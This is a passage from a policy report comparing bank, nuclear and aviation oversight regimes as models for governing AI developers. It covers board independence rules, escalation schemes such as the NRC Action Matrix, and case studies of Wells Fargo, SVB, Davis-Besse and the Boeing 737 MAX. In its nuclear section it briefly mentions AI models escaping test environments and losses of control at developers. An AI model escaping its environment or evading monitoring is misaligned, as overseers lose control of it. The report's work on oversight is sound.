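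A separate test covers smaller business ties. A director fails it if he or she works for an organisation whose payments to or from the bank exceeded $200,000 or 5% of that organisation's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three fiscal years. The 5% limit is generous to big companies. One with $10 billion in revenue could pay the bank $500 million a year without disqualifying its chief executive under this test.

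The FDIC raised the thresholds partly because small banks, especially rural ones, struggled to find people able and willing to serve. The change released about 780 banks from Part 363. About 1,000 remain, roughly as many as in 1993, and they hold about 95% of the industry's assets. Some critics objected that regulators would get less reliable financial reports from the banks that left. Those banks may keep their auditors anyway, since about 52% of the banks already outside Part 363 had an audit in 2025, but nearly half did not. The supervisor can waive the majority requirement for banks in the lowest tier that still cannot recruit enough independent directors.

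The FDIC will now adjust the asset thresholds for inflation every two years, or sooner if prices rise by more than 8%. Without these adjustments, inflation alone could push a bank into a stricter tier. The FDIC turned down requests to index the thresholds to economic growth, which would have raised them faster.

A bank's tier depends on its assets at the start of its fiscal year, and the bank has until the end of that year to change its committee. Suppose a bank with a calendar fiscal year passes $5 billion in February 2027. The higher tier first applies to it in January 2028, and it must replace any director who is not independent by the end of December 2028, almost two years after it passed $5 billion. Bankers had asked the FDIC to average assets over several quarters or years, which would have lengthened the delay for a steadily growing bank.

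### Risk committees and heightened standards

An audit committee mostly checks accounts of past events, and the Federal Reserve also requires larger institutions to have a committee that looks at what could go wrong. Under its 2019 version of Regulation YY, a bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets must have a separate risk committee of the board. The committee approves the company's risk policies, meets at least quarterly and includes someone with experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so the committee can hear about dangers the chief executive would rather not raise.

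Only the risk committee's chair has to be independent. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive, and must qualify as independent under securities rules. The other members can include executives. A bank with $5 billion in assets needs a fully independent audit committee, while a holding company with $50 billion needs only one independent director on its risk committee. Regulators probably accepted this because they wanted expertise on the risk committee. An AI developer's safety committee would have a job more like the risk committee's than the audit committee's.

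The OCC's heightened standards date from 2014 and apply to individual national banks rather than their parent companies. Under them, a bank should write down how much risk it will accept and divide responsibility among the three lines. At least two of its directors should be independent. The board or its audit committee should approve the hiring, removal and pay of the head of internal audit.

The standards cover banks with at least $50 billion in average assets, but the OCC can also apply them to a smaller bank if it finds that the bank's operations are "highly complex or otherwise present a heightened risk", according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*. The bank gets notice and a chance to respond. This power combines the advantages of scaled and triggered requirements, since the OCC can act on risks that a bank's size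 does not reflect, without waiting for a loss or proving that anyone broke the law. However, small banks cannot tell from a balance sheet whether they will be covered.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. The standards would then apply to eight banks instead of 38, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports a drop from 31 organisations to five, perhaps because some organisations own several of the banks. Inflation since 2014 would justify a threshold of only about $70 billion, so the proposal reflects a judgment that the standards suit far fewer banks. OCC (2025) argues that the change would reduce the burden on banks and focus the standards on those that pose the greatest risk to the system. American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks* reports that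 the agency expects the banks it releases to design their own risk frameworks voluntarily.

The proposal keeps the OCC's power to apply the standards to banks below the threshold, which would matter much more if the threshold rose. A bank with $600 billion in assets is now covered automatically, but under the proposal the OCC would have to make a specific finding before applying the standards to it.

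The OCC reversed itself faster on its standards for recovery planning, which prepares a bank to survive severe stress. It extended the standards to banks with at least $100 billion in assets in late 2024, then rescinded them altogether in March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). An agency can abandon thresholds that it set itself as easily as it can update them when they go out of date.

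### Private findings and public orders

Supervisors usually start in private. Examiners who find a problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that the board must see and that requires the bank to fix the problem. If the bank does not fix the problem, or the problem is serious, the supervisor can move to an informal agreement and then to a public order. It can also fine the bank or seek to remove directors and executives.

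In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for examiners' findings and enforcement actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*. Examiners must now base a finding on an actual violation of banking law, or on an imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm to the bank or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. An enforcement action for an "unsafe or unsound practice" must meet a higher standard, which requires that the practice has already materially harmed the bank, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the fund. Examiners can raise weaker concerns as "supervisory observations", which the bank may ignore and need not show to its board.

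This matters for oversight bodies because the new definition counts harm to only five of the six CAMELS components on which examiners rate banks. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* points out that it covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, but not management. An examiner who thinks that directors defer too much to the chief executive must now show how this could cost the bank money. But having a disqualified member on an audit committee breaks Part 363, so it could support a finding even without a loss. The OCC has also proposed to separate substantive violations from technical ones, according to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision rules*. If it does, the force of the independence rules will depend partly on whether it treats having a disqualified member as a substantive or a technical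 violation.

The agencies say that examiners had spent too much effort on policies and paperwork and too little on financial danger. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026) explains that the agencies also require less harm to justify a finding when a bank is larger, more complex or otherwise riskier. A bank's size therefore affects how soon supervisors step in, as well as its standing duties. The agencies exempted cases against individuals from the new rule because they did not want the size of someone's employer to decide whether misconduct had consequences.

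When the OCC acts against a bank, its consent orders commonly require the board to appoint a compliance committee of at least three people, a majority of whom must be directors who do not work for the bank or its affiliates. The committee monitors the bank's progress and reports to the board, which passes the reports to the OCC.

This is a weaker test of independence than Part 363. It covers only employment and lets executives hold a minority of the seats. The committee gets much of its strength from the supervisor, who reads its reports, can check them against the bank's records and can impose penalties for breaking the order. Such orders are meant to be temporary. The OCC may now terminate one once the bank has reached "substantial compliance", according to Mondaq. That gives the bank an achievable target, but some of the work may be unfinished when the extra scrutiny stops.

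### Prompt corrective action

Consent orders leave a lot to the supervisor's judgment. In the 1980s, supervisors misused that freedom by letting insolvent savings institutions stay open while the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 by creating prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels.

A bank's capital is roughly the amount it can lose before its depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets such as government bonds count for less than ordinary loans. Under the thresholds adopted in 2013, a bank needs total capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets to be well capitalised and 8% to be adequately capitalised. Below 6% it is significantly undercapitalised. It is critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity is 2%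 or less of its total unweighted assets. The rules also set minimums for narrower kinds of capital and for capital relative to unweighted assets.

Larkfield, an invented bank, has $10 billion in total assets, $8 billion in risk-weighted assets and $900 million of capital, all of it common equity. It then loses money on ordinary business loans, which count in full toward risk-weighted assets. Each dollar lost reduces its capital and both measures of its assets by a dollar.

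| Total losses | Capital left | Share of risk-weighted assets | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $900 million | 11.3% | Well capitalised | No extra restrictions |
| $220 million | $680 million | 8.7% | Adequately capitalised | Needs a waiver to accept deposits through brokers |
| $350 million | $550 million | 7.2% | Undercapitalised | Must file a plan to restore capital and restrict its growth |
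| $500 million | $400 million | 5.3% | Significantly undercapitalised | Supervisor must impose at least one further measure |
| $720 million | $180 million | 2.5% | Critically undercapitalised | Supervisor normally takes control within 90 days |

At the last step, Larkfield's equity is 1.9% of its remaining $9.28 billion in total assets. The bank still has some capital by design, because closing a bank before its capital is gone reduces the cost to the insurance fund.

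At the third step, Larkfield has about 45 days to file its plan. It also needs permission to open branches, buy other companies or enter a new line of business, and generally cannot pay dividends. At the fourth, the supervisor's powers include ordering Larkfield to sell shares, merge with another bank or hold a new election for its board. The supervisor can also order it to dismiss any director or senior executive who had served for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. The time limit protects people who had joined recently, perhaps to repair the damage. A dismissed director can ask for reinstatement, but must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover. If Larkfield fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, the supervisor can use these powers at the third step.

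The steps in prompt corrective action are predictable, and a bank's lobbyists cannot easily talk a supervisor out of them. Their weakness is that they depend on capital, which tends to fall after a bank has made its bad decisions. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office found that the system had not prevented heavy losses to the insurance fund in the financial crisis, and it recommended adding other triggers. Supervisors can treat a bank in unsafe condition as if it were in a lower capital category, but that restores the discretion Congress wanted to limit.

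### Wells Fargo and the asset cap

Wells Fargo got into trouble over its employees' conduct, not its capital. They had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, often to meet sales targets. In September 2016 the bank paid $185 million to settle with two federal agencies and the city of Los Angeles.

Nearly all of Wells Fargo's directors were formally independent at the time of the bank's sales misconduct, but they knew little about its scale. According to the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), managers told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over sales practices. The directors learned only from the 2016 settlements that the number was about 5,300. The committee had the formal right to ask, but it relied on the division under scrutiny for its figures.

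In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It also announced that the bank would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to:

1. write one plan to make its board's oversight effective and another to improve how it managed compliance and operational risk;
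2. get the Federal Reserve's approval for both plans, then adopt them and carry them out;
3. have an outside party review the improvements, to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.

The original timetable called for the outside review by the end of September 2018, but the cap lasted more than seven years. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the board had let management repeatedly submit seriously deficient plans to regulators. New directors had not been enough to make the board demanding, even under a public order. The chair and another director resigned within days of the report's publication.

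The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025. It said that Wells Fargo had met all the conditions for this, including the outside review, and that the order's other terms would continue until the bank met them too. Bank supervisors normally keep such reviews confidential, so outsiders have to take much of the improvement on trust.

The asset cap tied Wells Fargo's growth to its governance, which gave shareholders a reason to care about both. JPMorgan Chase, its larger rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion in assets between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo stayed about the same size. Unlike a fine, which would have been a one-off cost, the cap became more expensive every year that the work remained unfinished. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the cap, because Wells Fargo also hired a new chief executive from outside in 2019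 and was under several other regulatory orders at the same time.

The misconduct would be a difficult case under the OCC and FDIC's new approach. The bank initially refunded only about $2.6 million in fees, which was trivial for a company of its size, although later fines and lost business cost it billions. Examiners could still have acted on the legal violations once they had found them. But a finding that the board was too passive would have been difficult to justify before the scandal broke, when it would have done the most good.

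### Silicon Valley Bank and the slow timetable

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. Its parent grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, a day after the bank announced a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

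The Federal Reserve published its own account seven weeks later, in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which concluded, among other things, that the stricter rules for large banks arrived too slowly.

A holding company moved into the Federal Reserve's large-bank group when its assets averaged at least $100 billion over four quarters. SVB's parent had about $115 billion at the end of 2020, but its average for that year was about $93 billion. The average crossed the threshold early in 2021, and a new team of supervisors took over. They did not issue their first ratings under the large-bank system until August 2022. The parent failed before it faced the Federal Reserve's own stress test, which estimates losses in a severe recession and was not due until 2024, three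 years after the parent qualified as large.

Averaging and long transitions suit a bank that grows by a few per cent a year, because they give it time to hire people and build systems. SVB's parent roughly tripled in size in two years, so the rules that applied to it were always those for the smaller company it had recently been. The stress test might not have saved it anyway, since the scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession.

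Supervisors had noticed much of what was wrong at SVB. In 2021 they criticised how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued findings on its board's effectiveness, its risk management and its internal audit. When it failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022 supervisors decided to prepare an informal agreement requiring improvements, but they were still working on it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

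SVB had the oversight structure that the rules required, including a risk committee. But it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, and its board tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The review found that the board did not get adequate information from managers about the bank's risks and did not hold them accountable for managing them. An independent chair could do little about these risks when managers did not explain them and had no pay incentive to reduce them.

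Prompt corrective action did not help either, because it forces supervisors to act based on a bank's capital ratios, and SVB's were comfortably in the top category. At the end of 2022 SVB had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity, nearly as much as its parent's entire equity. The accounting rules kept those losses out of its capital, so its ratios stayed high even though it was one of the most endangered banks in the country.

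Barr's review partly blames rules that the Federal Reserve relaxed in 2019. It estimates that SVB's parent would have had about 9% less in easily sold assets than the earlier liquidity rule required in December 2022, and about 17% less in February 2023. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, argued after the failure that a bank with such an unusual business did not justify complex new rules for many others. Both can be right, since supervisors could have acted sooner with the powers they already had.

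Staff interviewed for the review said that, in the years before SVB failed, their superiors expected them to gather more evidence before reaching a critical conclusion and to reduce the burden on banks. The OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule likewise raises the standard for a finding. Its supporters can argue that many of SVB's 31 findings had little to do with the liquidity and interest-rate risks that caused it to fail, so a narrower list might have made the urgent ones harder to ignore. A narrower list would help only if supervisors then escalated faster. When SVB failed, the findings on its board were ten months old, and supervisors had not yet issued an order based on them.

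## Nuclear plant operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, publishes a table of what it will do as a plant's safety record gets worse, whereas nothing obliged bank supervisors to act on their findings about Silicon Valley Bank's board. A separate rule protects the company's own staff who check safety work, and it applies to every plant regardless of its record.

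### The permanent rule

Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations requires operators to have a quality assurance programme, whose staff check, audit and inspect work that affects safety. Criterion I gives these staff the authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that colleagues carry them out. They must report to a level of management that can give them this freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in an NRC presentation, 2009). CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations had the same wording in August 2026.

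An idle reactor costs its owner money every day, so an inspector who wants to delay a restart will face pressure to keep to the schedule. The rule addresses that pressure, and a similar rule at an AI developer would protect the people who test for dangerous capabilities from pressure to meet a launch date. But Criterion I lets quality assurance staff report to managers, and it does not require a reporting line to the board or the involvement of anyone from outside the company.

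According to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, operators must control changes to their quality assurance programmes and get the NRC's approval before making any change that reduces an earlier commitment.

Operators also have safety review committees. Typically, a committee of the plant's department heads reviews incidents and proposed changes for the plant manager, while a second committee takes a broader view and advises a senior executive. The second committee often includes outsiders, such as retired managers from other nuclear companies. Under a 1976 industry standard that the NRC endorsed, people responsible for running the plant can make up only a minority of its quorum. This limit is based on members' jobs rather than their financial ties, so the majority can still be company employees. Both committees mainly advise,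 and executives usually choose their members.

### The Action Matrix

The NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Critics had found the previous system inconsistent and "highly subjective", according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The newer process covers seven areas, including emergency preparedness and protection against sabotage, and uses two kinds of evidence.

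Performance indicators are numbers that operators report every quarter. There were nearly 20 when the Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed the scheme's first decade (UCS, 2011). One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which turns from Green to White above three. Inspection findings are faults in the operator's performance, which the NRC grades by how much risk they add. Where the NRC can model that risk, a Green finding adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at one in a million, Yellow at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000.

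The NRC uses the colours to place each plant in a column of the Action Matrix. The current version of the matrix is in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual for NRC staff.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response | Assessment of safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified | Routine inspections | None specified |
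| 2 | Other White results | NRC inspects the operator's analysis of the causes | None specified |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Deeper inspection; meeting with the NRC's regional head | NRC may request an independent one |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Broad inspection; written commitments; possible orders | Operator expected to commission a third-party one |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | NRC orders the plant to shut down | Operator expected to commission a third-party one |

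Safety culture includes whether employees feel free to raise concerns and whether managers deal with them. The manual distinguishes independent assessments from third-party ones. In Column 3, independent assessors can work for the operator, at another of its plants or at head office, as long as they have never been responsible for what they assess. Third-party assessors must come from outside the company. An AI rule could make the same distinction rather than call both kinds of assessment "independent".

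A hypothetical plant starts 2027 in Column 1. In February its engineers find a faulty backup pump, which the NRC grades White. The plant stays in Column 1 because its own staff found the fault, but inspectors will still review the operator's analysis. In May an NRC inspector finds another fault, also graded White, and the plant moves to Column 2.

In November, inspectors find a gap in Cotter Point's flood barriers and tell managers at a closing meeting. The NRC rates the finding Yellow in February 2028 but counts it from 1 October, the start of the quarter in which the meeting took place, which puts the plant in Column 3. Inspectors report another serious fault at a closing meeting in March, and the NRC confirms it as Yellow in June. This second finding counts from 1 January, when the flood finding was still open, so the plant is in Column 4 from that date. The same would be true if the operator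 had closed the flood finding a few weeks before the March meeting.

Cotter Point's operator must now explain itself to the NRC's commissioners, normally within six months, and hire outsiders to assess its safety culture. NRC inspectors then evaluate that assessment and carry out their own, unless they have validated the outsiders' methods and work. The procedure for this inspection also requires them to ask whether the NRC itself responded properly to the plant's decline. Even if the plant has closed every finding, it stays in Column 4 until inspectors confirm that it has kept its written commitments, and the NRC can continue some extra scrutiny for two years after that. Arkansas Nuclear One, a real plant with two Yellow findings, was in Column 4 from 2015 to 2018.

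The matrix also limits the regulator's discretion, much as prompt corrective action does for bank supervisors. NRC staff need approval from the agency's top staff official to depart from it, and that official must tell the commissioners. The matrix is less rigid in Column 4, where the only regulatory action the NRC must take is to put the operator's commitments in writing, and orders are optional.

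### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water. Before the discovery, the plant's performance indicators had been green, the NRC's best rating.

Staff had seen warning signs for years. They found acid deposits on the lid during refuelling shutdowns in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and did not remove all of them. From 1999, rust clogged the radiation monitors' filters, and workers at times had to change the filters every other day. Managers repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid, which would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

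Criterion I gave the plant's quality assurance staff the freedom to object throughout, but this was of little use while they believed that the lid was clean. Their audit of the 2000 shutdown praised engineers for their persistence in cleaning the lid, when deposits were still on it. The auditors seem to have relied on what the engineers told them. The company's safety review board did not catch the problem either. FirstEnergy, the owner, later concluded that managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required.

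Cost also influenced the regulator. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar reactor lids, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that they had done so largely to limit the financial impact on FirstEnergy.

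FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant stayed shut for two years. When the NRC allowed it to restart in March 2004, it ordered FirstEnergy to have outside organisations assess the plant's operations, engineering, safety culture and correction of its own problems every year for five years. FirstEnergy chose and paid the assessors, but it had to tell the NRC in advance who they were and what they would examine, and then send it the results. This reduced the risk that FirstEnergy would choose lenient assessors, without requiring the NRC to do the assessments itself.

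The NRC later built some of this into its general process. According to the revision history in the NRC's manual, the agency added guidance on independent assessments in December 2004, after its Davis-Besse task force recommended it. A 2006 revision added the expectation of a third-party safety culture assessment. These assessments still depend on a plant's colour ratings, so they would not have started at Davis-Besse before workers found the hole. An internal NRC review later recommended letting the agency evaluate safety culture at plants in Column 2 when circumstances warrant it. The current manual does not list such an evaluation under Column 2.

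### Fewer inspections since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, already required the agency to look for efficiencies.

In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 26 January, the commissioners made two changes to the matrix. White findings that the operator identifies no longer count, and several White results no longer add up to Column 3, as three in one performance area previously did. NRC staff had argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that accumulated White results had not moved any plant to Column 3 since 2015, but this also means that keeping the old rule would have imposed little burden. Several small faults can have a common cause, such as managers who ignore warnings. An operator with several White results in the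 same area must still look for a common cause, but the pattern alone no longer brings a deeper inspection.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) of 25 March made a larger change by approving cuts to routine inspections. Combined with other changes, these cuts reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site with two reactors would go from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250. A smaller team will inspect how well operators find and correct their own problems, and will do so every three years instead of every two. The commissioners had rejected the three-year interval in 2023.

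Security inspections will need about half the resources they used to, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 operators will also lead the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes.

The NRC argues that plants have become safer. Its staff found that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% in 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the scheme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. But these are industry-wide averages, which can hide problems at a single plant, and Davis-Besse's own numbers were good. Staff also reviewed 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 35% came from inspections of security, emergency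 preparedness and radiation safety, all of which the 2026 changes affect.

In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), an NRC employee said that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, said that "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems in the years before the Fukushima accident in Japan. The loss of staff adds to the concern. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

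The commissioners want an assessment of the combined effects by December 2028 and have said that inspections could increase again if safety declines significantly. But inspectors with fewer hours may take longer to notice a decline. The permanent rule could also change, because the NRC proposed a wider overhaul in July 2026 that includes quality assurance. It aims to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*. The overhaul would also cover existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

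### Why the scheme works, and disputes over grades

The matrix depends on measurements that both sides can check. An emergency shutdown is easy to count, and engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. But operators report the indicators themselves, so the NRC needs its own people on site. It stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and the 2026 cuts leave them in place. Operators pay for the inspectors' time through fees but do not choose the inspectors. The NRC oversees fewer than 100 reactors, so it can know each plant well.

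Grading is more contentious because one Yellow finding moves a plant to Column 3. Operators can appeal, but a finding counts until the NRC changes the grade in writing. They also dispute indicators. In 2025 the NRC ruled that an event at Turkey Point, a plant in Florida, counted under one of them.

The January 2026 change gives operators a reason to look harder for faults, but also to argue about who found them. NRC staff estimate that operators identified roughly 20% of White findings over ten years, a rough figure because old reports often do not make clear who deserved the credit. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, supported letting inspectors give operators this credit more readily. The commissioners received the proposal along with a formal internal objection to the new method for screening out minor findings, but the NRC has not published the objection.

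Only two plants have moved to Column 3 of the NRC's Action Matrix since 2016. That may reflect good performance, but it also means the matrix has rarely led to an outside review of safety culture. Internal reviewers and routine inspections are the only checks on most plants.

### What AI development has in common with nuclear power

Few companies develop AI, so placing two resident inspectors at each of the six signatories of the White House Accord would take twelve people. The difficulty would be finding twelve who understood the models and giving them a legal right to enter. The outside evaluators at OpenAI are there by invitation, and the federal testing centre is small.

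Measurable indicators of safety are mostly missing for AI developers. OpenAI disclosed far fewer losses of control to the public than to California, so even a simple count needs a common definition and someone to verify it. NRC staff can estimate how much a faulty pump adds to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can yet do the same for a faulty test environment. A regulator could still count simpler things, such as hours of testing without the usual monitoring, escapes from test environments or overdue repairs. These counts could support a series of increasingly strict steps for AI developers, although Davis-Besse showed that good numbers don't prove safety.

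AI models also change faster than nuclear plants. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, and a plant changes little in the months the NRC can take to grade a finding. If grading a finding about an AI model took six months, the developer could have replaced the model by then. Grades for the developer's monitoring systems or its procedure for stopping a test would stay relevant for longer.

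The NRC can also shut a plant down, because no one may operate a reactor without its licence. American AI developers don't need a licence to train or release a model, so a regulator that copied the matrix would have no equivalent of Column 5 unless legislators gave it the power to halt training and releases.

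## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly, relies much more on the manufacturer. More than 1,000 Boeing employees check the company's designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and their legal duty in that work is to the FAA. No oversight body at an AI developer has a comparable duty to a regulator.

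### How delegation works

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for a new design, for its production system and for each finished aircraft. Congress first allowed officials to delegate such checks in the 1920s. Under rules from 2005, the FAA can delegate some of them to a company by giving it an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing received its first ODA in 2009.

Boeing holds the authorisation, and the employees who do the delegated work are called unit members. For example, when Boeing's design engineers change a part, they assemble evidence that it meets the FAA's rules, and a unit member decides whether it does. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel, explains that when making such a decision, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing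 must also make sure the member's other duties do not conflict with the delegated work. The FAA audits the unit and can keep any task for itself.

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few people to do the work. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends the practice, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. AI regulators have an even greater shortage of experts, so a similar scheme might appeal to them. The drawback is that unit members still depend on Boeing for pay and promotion.

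### Pressure before the 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. MCAS contributed to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

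*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had several times failed to disclose important information to the agency. Some of them had raised concerns inside Boeing, but those concerns did not reach the FAA. The committee blamed "inherent conflicts of interest" in the oversight structure.

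The investigators also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegated employees. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, not how often pressure changed a decision. But official complaint counts are likely to miss employees who are afraid to report pressure.

Unit members who objected could not rely on the FAA to support them. FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA later investigated, sending Boeing letters in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on unit members, as Claims Journal (2020) reported.

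One party's staff wrote the House report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* in February 2021. The inspector general found that Boeing's structure did not ensure that delegated staff were "adequately independent". The FAA also did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so even a fully independent unit member would have been working for a regulator that had missed the main danger.

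### The 2020 Act

Less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that instruction, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. The FAA can now keep a task without first making a finding against the company.

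The Act also changed the position of the unit members. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* contains the main provisions:

- Neither Boeing nor the FAA may forbid a unit member to talk to FAA staff or ask their advice.
- The FAA must assign its own safety advisers to unit members at makers of large airliners and their engines.
- It must audit each unit at least once every seven years.
- Since January 2022 it has had to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft, engines or parts.

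Congress also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. A supervisor who does so personally faces a civil penalty, which gives middle managers a reason to be careful even if the company could easily afford a fine.

However, the text reproduced by FindLaw defines interference narrowly, as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or the presence of other duties that conflict with the delegated ones. A manager who gives a stubborn unit member a smaller raise a year later has probably not broken this rule. Unit members must report interference to an office at Boeing, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. They can also report it directly to the FAA, so Boeing cannot fully suppress a complaint.

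Pressure on unit members continued after the Act. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations in 2023 and 2024. Among other things, it alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

### The expert panel

The Act required the FAA to convene an outside panel on companies that design and build airliners under an ODA. Congress specified the panel's 24 seats, which went to people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers, among others. Members had to disclose financial interests in the industry, and each recommendation needed support from at least 18 of them. The panel could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees, which is much better access than most reviewers of AI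 developers have. However, confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing Boeing's proprietary information.

The panel read more than 4,000 pages, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had separated the unit's management from its design engineers in 2021, and the panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first. Some unit members reported that their bosses had treated them differently after a complaint, or had changed their assignments.

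Part of the reorganisation changed little in practice, because some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors who decided an engineer's pay also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's delegated work. When the FAA panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its protections worked, the company supplied none.

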